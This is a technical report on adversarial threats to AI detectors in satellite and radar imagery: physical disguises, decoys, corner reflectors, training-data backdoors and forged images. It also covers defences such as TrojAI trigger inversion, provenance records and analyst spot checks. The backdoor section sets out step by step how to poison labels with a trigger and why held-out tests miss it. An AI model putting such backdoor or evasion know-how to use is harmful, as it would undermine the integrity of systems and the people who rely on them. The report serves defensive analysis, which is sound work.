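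Russia may have had other reasons for putting tyres on its aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Russian Air Force Trades Efficacy for Survival Over Ukraine, USAFE Boss Says* describes them as protection against drone strikes and perhaps a way to reduce the heat the aircraft give off. The War Zone bases its case for deception on timing, since the tyres appeared just after Ukraine announced that it had modified its Neptune anti-ship missile to hit targets on land. A missile of this kind may compare its camera view with a stored picture of the target. It does not necessarily use a neural network, so a disguise that worked against it might fail against a detector used on satellite images, or vice versa.

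The tyres would not fool an analyst, since journalists with commercial images could see the bombers, tell the two types apart and count them. The effect on a detector is harder to predict. At 0.3 m per pixel, the 50 m wingspan of a Tu-95 covers about 167 pixels and a car tyre about two, so the tyres change the texture of the aircraft's upper surface but leave its outline intact. A detector that relies mostly on outlines should still find the bomber, but one that relies on smooth, pale metal might not.

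Researchers could measure this cheaply using satellite images that show bombers of one type at the same base, some carrying tyres and some not, so that light, weather and sensor are the same for both groups. The difference in recall between the groups, across several detectors, would quantify Moore's claim.

If the tyres do confuse its detector, the agency can retrain it on images of aircraft with tyres. Xataka On's *Russia has been camouflaging some of its fighters and bombers with tires* points out that the opponent can then put something else on the aircraft. Tyres also inconvenience the opponent, because ground crews have to remove them before the aircraft can fly.

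### Painted outlines and inflatable decoys

A disguise is meant to stop the detector from finding a real aircraft, while a decoy is meant to make it report one that doesn't exist. An inflatable decoy is three-dimensional, casts a shadow and can fool people as well as networks. An outline painted on tarmac is flat and casts no shadow, so an analyst with a sharp image would probably dismiss it.

A detector might not notice that a painted aircraft has no shadow. During training, it learns only the distinctions it needs to separate aircraft from whatever else is in the images. If the training set contains thousands of real aircraft and no painted ones, a cross-shaped outline may be enough to identify an aircraft, and nothing in the training penalises the network for ignoring the shadow. The developer could fix this by adding images of painted outlines labelled "not an aircraft", but only if they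 anticipated such decoys. This conclusion is inferred from how training works, and a detector trained on images with clear shadows might in fact rely on them.

Russia seems to have used both methods together. Oleniak writes in *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* that the Russians also "painted aircraft and then covered them with tires", which probably refers to outlines painted on the ground. If so, this complicates the idea that the tyres were meant to defeat a detector. Tyres that stopped a detector recognising a real bomber should also stop it counting a painted one, which would waste the decoy. Putting tyres on both makes more sense if the aim was to make real and painted bombers look alike, either to a missile or to a person looking at a blurred image.

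Decoys can also overwhelm analysts. Zhang and colleagues describe a scenario in which analysts review every detection, and enough false ones would take up all their time until the agency had to ignore the software. Suppose analysts can check 100 detections a day and the detector normally produces 60. If the opponent paints 240 aircraft outlines and the detector reports them all, analysts can check only a third of the 300 detections, and two thirds of the real targets wait. The analysts would recognise the trick on the first day, but until the developer retrained the detector, they would have to set aside the painted sites by hand, and the opponent could park real aircraft there.

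### Corner reflectors in radar images

RAND did measure a cheap, unoptimised disguise against radar. A corner reflector consists of three metal plates joined at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. A radar pulse that enters it bounces off the plates and returns the way it came, so a small reflector appears as a very bright spot. Engineers express the strength of an echo as a radar cross-section, σ, measured in square metres. For three square plates of width a, and a radar of wavelength λ, its peak value is:

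σ = 12πa⁴ / λ²

For plates 1 ft (0.305 m) wide and a wavelength of 2.5 cm, the radar cross-section σ is about 520 m², close to the 500 m² that Zhang and colleagues give for a reflector of that width. σ grows with the fourth power of the width, so doubling the width makes the echo 16 times stronger. A reflector also has no fine detail for the sensor to lose, so it avoids the main weakness of a small printed pattern.

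Zhang and colleagues trained a RetinaNet detector to find military vehicles in radar images and identify which of ten types each one was. The vehicle images came from the MSTAR collection and were pasted into larger radar scenes. The researchers then added the simulated echo of a 1 ft reflector to the images.

| Test images | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at the centre of vehicles | 32% |
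| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflectors at the centre of vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

The reflectors cut the detector's mAP by more than two fifths, and placing them required no knowledge of the model. mAP also falls when the detector finds a vehicle but names the wrong type, so the drop does not show how many vehicles it missed. If the detector boxed a missile launcher and called it a tank, an analyst would still have a reason to open the image.

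Retraining helped the defender against the disguise that Zhang and colleagues had already tried, a reflector at the centre of the vehicle. They also tried every possible position for three reflectors on a few images, and found that the reflectors did the most harm when grouped near one vehicle. They did not report whether the retrained detector worked against reflectors in other positions.

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, studied where to place reflectors in much more detail. They simulated four reflectors, each 0.3 m wide, on and around MSTAR vehicles. To choose each reflector's position and direction, they used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best of many trial layouts. Each layout was scored over many viewing directions, because a real opponent may not know where the radar will be.

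Their main target was AConvNet, a classifier designed for radar images that was 99.6 percent accurate on unaltered ones. With the four reflectors in place, it mislabelled 69.1 percent of the images it had previously labelled correctly, and eight optimised reflectors raised that to 82.2 percent. Four reflectors at random positions and angles, still facing four different quarters, fooled it only 7.4 percent of the time. A layout designed on AConvNet also fooled AlexNet, a different network, 76.9 percent of the time, although layouts transferred less well between other pairs of models.

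The hardware is cheap, but nearly all of the effect came from optimisation. An opponent who scattered reflectors around a vehicle without a model to test them on would have gained little against this classifier. The RAND experiment did find a large effect, but there the reflector sat on the middle of the vehicle, and the detector had to find the vehicle as well as classify it.

The attack may be weaker or stronger in reality than the 69.1 percent suggests. MSTAR images have no absolute brightness scale, so Lemeire and colleagues had to assume how bright a reflector would look beside a vehicle, and they set its peak at half the vehicles' average maximum brightness. They also tested only a classifier, which receives an image already centred on the vehicle, so a wrong label means the vehicle was misidentified, not hidden.

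### Whether networks weaken radar analysis

Zhang and colleagues conclude that recognition networks "do not appear to introduce adversarial vulnerabilities" that an opponent would exploit against radar in practice. They argue that small reflectors stop working once the defender retrains, and that reflectors large enough to hide a vehicle in glare would also hide it from people but could not move with it. Transmitters that send false echoes would also fool people, but they need very accurate tracking of the radar. The researchers also dismiss other kinds of concealment, such as radar-absorbing paint, which they consider too expensive for ground vehicles.

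The argument about large reflectors conflicts with one of the paper's endnotes, which suggests hiding mobile vehicles completely by mounting several reflectors on them. This doesn't weaken the conclusion much, because complete glare would keep an analyst from seeing the vehicles with or without a network.

The argument about retraining is weaker, because the defender has to discover the disguise first. Zhang and colleagues answer that reflectors are conspicuous. Bright spots in radar images are usually man-made, and simple software can find them without a neural network and flag them for a person or an optical satellite to check. That would work in open desert, but it would produce far too many alerts in a port or a town, where metal corners are everywhere. Even in the desert, an opponent could put out a hundred spare reflectors with nothing beside them. In RAND's test, random reflectors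 left the detector's score unchanged, but each would trigger a bright-spot alert.

Lemeire and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that the attacker has less need to be subtle because radar images are hard for people to interpret and the defender therefore probably depends on software. Both teams could be right about different stages of the work. A trained analyst who opened the image would notice the bright spots, but the shortage of trained radar analysts is a reason to let software decide which images to open. Neither team showed its altered images to analysts.

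RAND's conclusion also excludes digital attacks and decoys. Corner reflectors are an obvious choice for radar decoys. Single reflectors placed at random did not confuse RAND's detector, but groups arranged to resemble a tank's pattern of bright points might. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a defender can easily correct for one simple reflector tactic after noticing it.

None of these radar results comes from a flight. Lemeire and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that nobody had physically demonstrated such an attack against a SAR system and that research remained confined to simulation. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) describes a patch that weakens part of the radar image instead of adding bright spots, and links it to electronic jamming. Zhang, Qin and Wang report that the patch degraded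 several detectors while remaining hard to see, but they present it as a step towards a physical attack.

Reflectors are still easier to get into an image than printed patterns. Radar engineers routinely put corner reflectors on the ground to calibrate their sensors, so a radar satellite can certainly detect one. It is not yet known whether a real reflector would still fool the network if it were a few centimetres out of place and a few degrees off its planned angle.

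### Disguises that fool only the network

A cheap disguise that fools the network but not an analyst counts as an added vulnerability wherever the agency relies on the network's output instead of having an analyst look at the image. Before the agency used software, the opponent would have needed a hangar, a tarpaulin or a convincing dummy. If tyres are now enough, the network has made deception cheaper, and the fourth condition is met. Where analysts still open every image, the tyres don't work, because the analysts can see the bomber underneath.

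Engels-2 is therefore a poor place to exploit this weakness. Analysts probably examine imagery of a strategic bomber base themselves. The danger is greater at the many lesser airfields for which an agency buys automated aircraft counts, such as the counts Maxar agreed to supply to NGA.

Suppose eight bombers stand at such an airfield and the detector misses every one that carries tyres. If the opponent puts tyres on five of them, the count suddenly drops from eight to three, which may prompt someone to look. If the bombers arrive at night and have tyres on by morning, the count never includes them. But the crews must remove the tyres before take-off, so the count would jump just when the agency most wants a warning. If the opponent instead painted an outline under each parked bomber, a detector that mistakes outlines for aircraft would still report eight after all of them had left.

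The agency can retrain against any one of these tricks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a fix takes days to weeks, which is plausible for tyres because a developer could paste them digitally onto existing pictures of bombers, but the opponent can replace the tyres with straw bales in an afternoon.

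## Provenance of training data, models and images

To retrain a detector against tyres or straw bales, an agency needs new labelled images. Someone who can tamper with those images or labels, or who supplies the network's starting weights, can give the detector a weakness of their choosing before it goes into use. Agencies guard against this with provenance, the checkable record of where an image, label or model came from and what people and software have done to it since. Provenance also matters for the images that a finished detector examines, because an opponent may have forged them.

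### How a backdoor gets into a network

Poisoning is the corruption of a model's training data or weights. The simplest version is label flipping, in which the attacker changes correct labels to wrong ones. If a training set contains 2,000 missile launchers and a corrupt labeller marks 600 of them as fuel trucks, the network learns to classify some launchers as fuel trucks. The attack is crude because it makes the network worse at recognising launchers in general, so a test on correctly labelled images would probably expose it.

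A backdoor is harder to notice, because the model errs only when a chosen trigger appears. To plant one through the training data, an attacker would:

1. choose a trigger, such as a white square of a certain size;
2. add it to some of the training images that show launchers;
3. change the labels on those images to "fuel truck", or delete the boxes so that the detector learns to report nothing;
4. wait for the developer to train the network and put it into use;
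5. display the trigger whenever a launcher has to go unreported.

In effect, the developer then trains the network to minimise a sum of two errors:

E = E_clean + λ · E_trigger

E_clean is the error on ordinary images with their true labels, and E_trigger is the error on images with the trigger, measured against the attacker's labels. The weight λ depends on how many images the attacker has altered. Reducing one error hardly conflicts with reducing the other if the trigger is rare in unaltered images, so the network can learn to recognise launchers and to ignore any launcher beside a white square.

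Developers usually test a network on images they held back from training. If none of those images contains the trigger, the test will not detect the backdoor, however large the test set is. If the images come from the poisoned collection, some will contain the trigger, but these will also have the attacker's labels, so the test will count the network's wrong answers on them as correct.

### Who touches the labels

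An agency cannot label enough images with its own analysts. Federal News Network (2024) reported in September that NGA would soon seek bids for a data-labelling contract with an expected ceiling of more than $700 million. NGA's director at the time, Frank Whitworth, said it would be the largest such effort in the US government. Work on that scale needs many people to draw boxes around objects, others to check the boxes, and software to store and move the results. An attacker could get in through any of these people or systems.

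A single corrupt labeller can do harm out of proportion to their share of the work if they label images of a rare object. If 500 people divide the labelling equally, each contributes 0.2 percent of the labels, and corrupting that share is unlikely to damage the detector as a whole. But if the collection has only 400 images of a new launcher and one small team labels them all, a member who alters 40 of those labels corrupts 10 percent of the network's training examples of that launcher.

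The contractor could have two people label each image separately and a third settle any disagreement. This would catch most false labels from one person, but not an attacker who alters the images and leaves the labels correct. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, trace such "clean-label" attacks to an earlier paper, *Poison Frogs!*, which describes poisoning a training set without making any single example look suspicious.

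### Tests on overhead images

*Susceptibility & defense of satellite image-trained convolutional networks to backdoor attacks* (Brewer, Lin and Runfola, 2022) is, by its own account, the first published test of backdoors in networks trained on satellite images. According to a survey, *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022), the researchers added a white patch of 25 by 25 pixels to some training images, gave those images false labels, and trained VGG-16, a common classifier. They used the UC Merced image collection, which has 21 kinds of land use at 0.3 m per pixel, and a set of images for judging road quality.

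Brewer and colleagues found that susceptibility to the attack ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending strongly on the targeted classes and on features common in satellite images. Part of the reason may be that a plain white square resembles a pale roof. An attacker therefore could not assume that a given trigger would work for a given target, but could test it on public images first.

Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, tried to make the trigger invisible. They used a wavelet transform, which separates an image's broad areas of light and dark from its fine detail, and blended the broad areas of each training image with those of a trigger image:

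a′ = 0.6a + 0.4t

The coarse part of the original is a, the coarse part of the trigger image is t, and a′ replaces a. They kept the original's fine detail, so the edges of roofs and aircraft stayed sharp. They poisoned 30 percent of the training images (315 of the 1,050 from UC Merced) and gave each one the next label on the list, so that "airplane" became "baseball diamond". They also tested the white square for comparison. The table gives their results for one classifier, ResNet18, on UC Merced and on AID, a larger collection from Google Earth.

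| Training images | UC Merced: accuracy without trigger | UC Merced: errors with trigger | AID: accuracy without trigger | AID: errors with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.7% | – | 94.7% | – |
| Poisoned with white square | 83.7% | 45.1% | 93.1% | 93.6% |
| Poisoned with blended trigger | 93.8% | 88.8% | 93.6% | 97.6% |

On UC Merced, the white square lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 points, a drop that a developer would probably investigate. The blended trigger lowered it by 1.9 points, to 93.8 percent, or about 20 more errors on the 1,050 test images. A buyer who had never seen a clean version of that classifier would have no reason to think 93.8 percent was low.

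The last column for each collection counts every wrong label on an image with the trigger, whatever caused it. Replacing 40 percent of an image's coarse pattern might confuse a clean network too, and the main comparison does not show how often it did. The measure is more misleading for segmentation, where Dräger and colleagues measure the share of pixels labeled wrongly. On one dataset, the white square scored about 16 percent against a model called PSPNet, but even a clean segmentation model mislabels many pixels.

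The blended trigger also covers the whole image, so the attacker has to edit image files both in the training set and when the network is in use. An intruder who can edit files at that later stage could hide a launcher in simpler ways, as with the digital attacks on finished models.

Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues (2023), in *Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery*, tested an attack closer to what an opponent could do from outside. They trained a classifier to detect whether SpaceNet images of Shanghai contained a building. They added patches only to training images without buildings and kept the correct labels. They hoped the network would learn to associate a patch with "no building", so that a patch on a roof would later hide the building. They added the patches digitally but imitated a physical attack by keeping them off water and, in the test images, inside the outlines of roofs.

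The attack hardly worked. The unpoisoned classifier was 93 percent accurate. In the attack's best result, with patches in 1 percent of the training images, the poisoned classifier kept 89 percent of that accuracy on images with patched roofs, so it was right about 83 percent of the time. With the same kind of patch in 10 percent of the training images, it kept 99 percent. A trigger should get stronger as the network trains on more examples of it, so the best result may have been chance. The patches also covered parts of roofs, and Lanier and colleagues had designed them to fool a similar classifier, so a network trained on clean images might have lost just as much accuracy, but their results do not include that control.

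They call the attack "very weak" and suggest several reasons. The patches varied from image to image, and the classifier may not have been accurate enough for the attack to work. They also suggest that the network could fit the labels without learning the patch, which seems the most convincing reason, because an image of empty ground already matches the label "no building". In the usual backdoor, the label is false and only the trigger accounts for it.

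These experiments suggest that controlling the labels gives an attacker much more power than placing objects in front of the camera. They don't prove that false labels are essential, because they used different images, models and triggers. It is also uncertain how much of the data an attacker would need to poison. Dräger and colleagues corrupted nearly a third of their training images, which few attackers could do to a government archive. Reese and colleagues cite work in other fields where 1 percent was enough, and in some cases 0.005 percent. In a collection the size of xView, which has about a million objects, those shares would be 10,000 and 50 objects.

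### Ordinary objects as triggers

Most of the overhead experiments concern classifiers, whereas an agency searching for vehicles uses detectors. *DETOUR* (2026) says that researchers have explored backdoors less in detectors than in classifiers, because a detector must both locate and label each object. The existing attacks on detectors suit concealment well, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists several that make objects disappear from a detector's output.

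Some backdoor attacks use real objects as triggers. *BadDet+* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the trigger was a particular T-shirt or a basketball. In another, the attacker trained the detector to associate a trigger in the background with the absence of an object. Other researchers have used combinations of objects, according to *CIS-BA* (2025). In overhead imagery, the equivalent might be two lorries parked at right angles beside a launcher, which an analyst would probably not find suspicious.

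A trigger of this kind would avoid the main problem with printed patches, which had to exploit an unaltered network and usually did so with fine detail that a satellite can't resolve. A backdoored network has learned to respond to its trigger, so the trigger can be coarse. The 25-pixel white square would be 7.5 m wide at 0.3 m per pixel, about the size of a large tarpaulin. The opponent would not need the network's weights either, since it chose the trigger. Once someone had planted such a backdoor, a tarpaulin could be enough to hide a launcher from the network, though an analyst could still see it.

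The trigger must still be unusual. If a white square made the detector ignore launchers, pale roofs might do the same, and the resulting misses could lead testers to the backdoor. The trigger must also work when photographed by a real camera. *BadDet+* notes that attacks trained with artificial triggers transferred poorly to real traffic signs, and that the researchers who reported this improved the results by training with pictures of real triggers. In 2022, *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* called physical backdoors in Earth observation an open question, and the later detector experiments described here do not settle it because they used everyday scenes.

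An opponent can also influence the training data without access to the files, because the agency collects images of the opponent's territory. NGA feeds analysts' observations back into its AI systems. If an analyst mistakes an inflatable launcher for a real one, the image may become a training example labelled "launcher". If an analyst misses a real launcher under a net, the image may enter the training set without a box around the launcher, and training will then penalise the detector for finding it. One such error among thousands of examples would have little effect. But if the opponent deceives analysts in the same way at dozens of sites, later models could learn the mistake and repeat it in places those analysts never examined.

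### Models and detections from outside

An agency that controls its labels may still build on someone else's network. Bai and colleagues showed that an opponent can use a public backbone to design attacks on models built from it. The backbone could also contain a backdoor from the start. Reese and colleagues describe BadNets, the first backdoor attack on image classifiers, which could survive retraining for a new task, and BadEncoder, which corrupts a public image encoder so that the backdoor passes to many different models built on it. A developer could therefore use clean images and labels for the final layers and still end up with a backdoored detector.

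Downloaded model files can also carry ordinary malware, which endangers the computer that opens them. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a Sandia National Laboratories study, reports that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, in early 2024 and were still finding some a year later. Those files exploited a storage format that lets a file run code when someone opens it. A scanner can search for such code, but this doesn't reveal a backdoor in the weights, which consists only of numbers that look much like any other weights.

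Developers often compress a network before they install it on a drone, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. Smith and Ingram cite experiments, including some on object detectors, in which compression activated malicious behaviour. A model could therefore pass every test at full size but fail in the field after compression, so testers need to examine the version that will run on the drone.

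Purchased detections are harder to check than purchased models. Under orders like Maxar's and BlackSky's, a company can deliver counts and boxes without handing over its network. The agency then has no weights to inspect and may not know whose images or labels the company used. It can compare a sample of the boxes with the images, but this is unlikely to reveal a rare trigger. If an opponent uses the trigger on two images a year, analysts who check a random 1 percent of deliveries have about a 2 percent chance of seeing either image.

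A buyer who gets the weights can test some of the seller's claims. Lanier and colleagues trained classifiers on images of Rio de Janeiro, Shanghai and Las Vegas, then measured each classifier's error on all three cities. They report that each classifier's error was usually lowest on the city it had been trained on. They present this as a way to steal information about a model, but a buyer could use it to check whether a detector was trained on images of the promised region. This check could not reveal a few dozen poisoned images among thousands.

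### What TrojAI found

The research agency IARPA spent several years on finding backdoors in finished models through its TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020. Reese and colleagues explain that the programme concentrated on finished models because organisations often get them from vendors or public sites and can see little or none of the training data. The organisers built sets of clean and backdoored models, and research teams wrote software to tell them apart. The National Institute of Standards and Technology helped run the tests and kept a public leaderboard. The first tasks involved image classifiers, and the organisers added object detectors in 2022.

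One of the two main approaches the teams developed is weight analysis, in which software looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model on any images. It is fast and works best on small models, when the tester has a reference set of similar models to compare. In large networks, a backdoor's effect on the weights can be too small to detect. An agency that buys one large detector may also lack a reference set.

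Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour. In an early version, Neural Cleanse, the tester takes some clean images x and, for each class c, searches for a pattern p and a mask m that make the model f assign every image to that class:

minimise Σ L(f((1 − m) · x + m · p), c) + λ · |m|

The mask determines which pixels the pattern replaces, L is the model's error against class c, and |m| is the size of the mask. Suppose that for most classes, it takes a pattern of about 6,000 pixels to make the model assign any image to that class, but for "fuel truck" it takes only 600. The tester would suspect that someone had trained the model to have a shortcut to "fuel truck". The search takes much more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the most successful approach in the tests, especially as the models grew.

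This version assumes the trigger is a small pattern that makes the model predict one class, whereas Dräger's trigger covers the whole image and shifts each class to a different one. Testers can adapt the search, as TrojAI's teams did for object detectors and other tasks, but an attacker can also test a backdoored model against published detection methods before supplying it.

Reese and colleagues report that a detection technique for one domain often failed in another, for instance when teams moved from images to language. Brewer and colleagues found two existing defences generally ineffective on satellite images. *Deep Learning from Space* (Brewer, 2022) identifies them as Neural Cleanse and activation clustering. Activation clustering sorts the network's internal values for all the training images of one class into two groups, on the theory that poisoned images will form their own group.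 But a class of satellite images may split naturally, for example into harbours with large ships and harbours with yachts, which could hide the split between poisoned and clean images.

Defenders who find a backdoor may not be able to remove it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal without damage to normal performance an unsolved scientific problem. The methods in the programme could reduce the threat, but defenders could not be certain that a repaired model was clean. For an important detector, it would be safer to discard the model and train a new one on trusted data, which is possible only if the agency knows which data it can trust.

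The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a network learns without any attacker, such as a bomber detector's reliance on pale concrete. An opponent could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, and someone with the model's weights could search for it by trigger inversion. Clean provenance does not protect against natural trojans, because they can arise even when every image and label in the training set is genuine.

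### Forged and altered images

A forger can also falsify the images that the network examines. In *Deep Fake Geography?* (2021), Zhao and colleagues used a generative network to redraw part of Tacoma, Washington, in the style of Seattle or Beijing. The road layout stayed the same, but the buildings and greenery changed. Newer image generators can fill in a selected part of a real photograph, which would better suit an opponent who needed to remove one launcher from an image of a base and leave the rest unchanged.

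Governments can fake satellite evidence without such tools. In July 2014, the Russian defence ministry released satellite pictures to support its account of how flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine. Bellingcat, an investigative group, concluded the following year that the ministry had misdated some of the pictures and altered others. Misdating a picture can mislead an analyst as badly as altering it, and leaves no trace in the picture for image-checking software to detect.

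*GDD* (2026) presents a new collection of real and fake overhead images and says that fake satellite imagery can now pass human visual inspection. The collection is partly a response to two earlier ones, each with millions of samples, that had poor visual quality, used too few kinds of image generator and took their real images from a single source. Software trained on those earlier collections might recognise the faults of a particular generator and miss better fakes.

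Careful forgeries take a long time to make, which keeps good test sets small. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026) describes a prototype dataset of 30 authentic images and 30 altered ones, each with a map of the changed pixels. The methods of alteration include copy-and-paste and filling in areas with an image generator. If a program caught 27 of the 30 altered images, its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 74 to 97 percent.

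The broadest comparison of such programs comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the US government. In *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*, Zaveri and Maiya (2026) tested 20 network designs on authentic images, generated images, images with adversarial patches, and images with slightly altered pixels. Some of the networks had first been trained on everyday photographs and others on satellite images, and some were vision-language models.

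The networks were generally better at separating generated images and patches from authentic ones when the test images resembled the training images. They had the most trouble telling authentic images from those with slight pixel changes. They performed worse on kinds of manipulation they had not trained on and on images from other collections. Zaveri and Maiya warn that a network that does well on a benchmark may not screen images reliably in practice.

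They also used equal numbers of real and forged images, whereas forgeries in an agency's archive should be rare. Suppose a program catches 95 percent of forgeries and wrongly flags 5 percent of real images. If one image in 10,000 is forged, the program will raise about 500 false alarms for each forgery it finds. Analysts could not investigate them all, so the agency might use the program only on images that come from doubtful sources or support an important decision.

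A forgery too crude to deceive an analyst may still deceive the detector. As with decoys, the network adds a weakness only in such cases, because a forgery that deceives analysts would work without it. For example, a forger might paste the same aircraft onto an apron eight times, with every shadow pointing the wrong way. An analyst would soon notice, but an automated count might rise by eight, and the false count could reach a report if nobody opened the image.

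### What signatures and records can prove

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file. The SHA-256 method produces 256 bits from a file of any size, and changing one pixel of an image gives a different code. If an agency receives an image's original hash through a channel it trusts, it can calculate the hash again and compare the two to check whether the file has changed.

A digital signature adds the sender's identity. The satellite operator signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed that exact file. An intruder who steals the key can sign forgeries, and one who alters the image before the operator signs it gets a valid signature on a false picture. It is therefore best to sign the image as close to the sensor as possible.

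Legitimate processing makes this harder because it changes the pixels, so the original hash no longer matches. A scene cut into 4,600 tiles needs 4,600 new hashes and a record linking each tile to the original scene and to the software that made the tile. A developer who compresses a network for a drone likewise needs a new hash and a record linking the compressed network to the original and to the compression software.

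The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, publishes a standard for attaching a provenance record to an image. These records, called content credentials, can state what device or program made a picture and how it was later edited, and a signature protects them from later changes. Software can strip out the credentials, so a picture without them may still be genuine. If an opponent paints the shape of an aircraft on the tarmac and a satellite photographs it, the picture may mislead even though its time, place, sensor and signature are all authentic.

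A lineage record follows each item from its source through labelling and training to the finished model, but it cannot show whether a label is correct. It can show that a named person labelled an object "fuel truck" on a certain day and that nobody has changed the label since. If the object was a launcher, the record preserves the mistake, and only someone who looks at the image again or has other evidence about the site can correct it.

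In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published *AI Data Security*, which advises organisations to track the origin of their data, check hashes and use digital signatures for trusted versions. Smith and Ingram give similar advice for downloaded models and recommend testing them on an isolated system first. Reese and colleagues say that no single safeguard is enough and recommend combining provenance checks with careful data selection, input filters and continuous monitoring of the model's behaviour.

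Hashes and signatures mainly stop outsiders from swapping or altering files. They do much less against a corrupt labeller, whose false labels enter the collection through the proper channel and receive valid signatures. Lineage records help most after such a labeller is discovered. If an agency learns that someone has been mislabelling launchers for months, it can find every image that person handled, have others relabel those images, and list every model trained on them. Without the records, it would have to choose between relabelling the whole collection and continuing to use detectors that might contain a backdoor.

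## Whether analysts and other sensors catch the errors

A detector may miss a launcher because of a printed pattern, a few tyres or a planted backdoor, but the opponent gains nothing if an analyst or another sensor finds the launcher anyway. The fifth condition for an added vulnerability is that the model's error goes uncorrected through the rest of the workflow and affects the report. Whether this happens depends first on which images people open.

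### Why triage hides missed targets

When a network sorts the images, analysts mostly review what it flags. They can correct its false alarms, but they never see most of the targets it misses.

Suppose a detector processes 100,000 image tiles a day, of which 200 contain a target. Its recall is 90 percent, and it raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other tiles. It flags 180 tiles with a target and 998 without one, or 1,178 in all. The analysts reject the 998 and confirm the 180. The other 20 targets are among the 98,822 unflagged tiles, which the analysts have no reason to open.

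If an opponent finds a disguise that halves recall to 45 percent, the detector flags 1,088 tiles and misses 110 targets. The analysts' queue is about 8 percent shorter, and nothing in it looks wrong.

The clearest sign of the attack would be a drop in confirmed targets from 180 to 90. An agency that had been following those launchers would probably ask where the rest had gone, but it would see the same drop if the opponent had driven them into sheds. A smaller attack would hardly change the count. If the opponent disguised only ten launchers and the detector missed all ten, analysts would confirm 171 targets instead of 180.

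### What spot checks cost

The agency can have analysts open a random sample of the unflagged tiles. A 1 percent sample would contain an average of 0.2 missed targets a day before the attack and 1.1 a day during it. Even during the attack, the sample would contain no missed targets on one day in three.

One missed target is weak evidence of an attack, because the detector misses some targets even without one. The agency therefore needs a rule for when to investigate. The table lists a threshold for each sample size, chosen so that fewer than 2 percent of days without an attack would trigger an investigation.

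| Share of unflagged tiles checked | Tiles to open | Time at 5 seconds each | Missed targets found, no attack | Missed targets found, attack | Finds that trigger an investigation | Chance of noticing the attack that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 989 | 1.4 hours | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2 | 30% |
| 5% | 4,946 | 6.9 hours | 1.0 | 5.5 | 4 | 81% |
| 10% | 9,891 | 13.7 hours | 2.0 | 11.0 | 6 | 97% |

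A 10 percent check would almost certainly expose the attack, but analysts would have to open nine times as many tiles as the detector flagged. Ten days of 1 percent checks would provide about the same evidence, but that would be too late if the opponent needs the disguise only for a weekend.

These figures also hold only if the checkers recognise every target they see. In an Israeli experiment described below, expert radar analysts working without help found only about 64 percent of targets. At that rate, a 1 percent check during the attack would find 0.7 missed targets a day.

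Analysts find missed targets much faster by checking likely places than by checking tiles at random. Suppose half of the missed targets are in the 2 percent of unflagged tiles that show airfields, barracks and known launch sites. Analysts could open all 1,978 tiles in under three hours and find 55 missed targets, whereas a random check of the same size would find about two. An opponent who guessed the rule would hide its launchers somewhere else, so the agency would still need some random checks.

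Analysts could also check the tiles that scored just below the detection threshold. This would catch a disguise that lowers the score slightly, but would miss a strong pattern that pushes the score far below the threshold.

### How analysts respond to wrong cues

Analysts do open the flagged tiles, but the network's boxes may influence what they see there. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Errors of omission matter more for hidden targets. If the detector boxes a fuel truck but not the launcher beside it, an analyst who opens the tile may still notice the launcher.

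The most relevant experiment, reported in *The effects of the reliability of an automatic target recognition system* (Setter, Marciano and colleagues, 2015), tested 12 expert radar-image analysts working in the Israeli Air Force. Each image contained 10 to 18 objects, a mix of targets and distractors. In half of the test blocks, red rectangles marked the objects that a simulated recognition system had picked out. The analysts knew what share of the rectangles were right.

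| Share of rectangles that were right | Targets marked, no rectangles | Targets marked, with rectangles | Distractors marked, no rectangles | Distractors marked, with rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 71% | 18% | 27% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 24% | 23% |
| 33% | 66% | 52% | 26% | 21% |

With the least reliable system, the experts found 14 percentage points fewer targets than they did with no system at all. Setter and colleagues conclude that the rectangles changed how willing the analysts were to call something a target, and not how well they could tell targets from distractors. They measured that ability with a standard score:

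d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of targets marked, F is the share of distractors marked, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination. They found no significant effect of reliability on the change in d′, but 12 people are too few to rule out a modest one. The average rates in the table give a d′ of 1.06 without the worst rectangles and 0.87 with them, which hints at some loss of ability. (The differences in d′ that the paper prints have the opposite sign to the scores beside them, so the direction of the individual results is unclear.)

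Setter and colleagues told the analysts how reliable the system was, and the analysts adjusted. An attacker would lower the reliability without telling anyone, so analysts would keep trusting the system as much as they did before. The experiment also does not separate targets inside the rectangles from those outside them. Comparing the two would best measure the harm when a detector misses something in an image that people do open.

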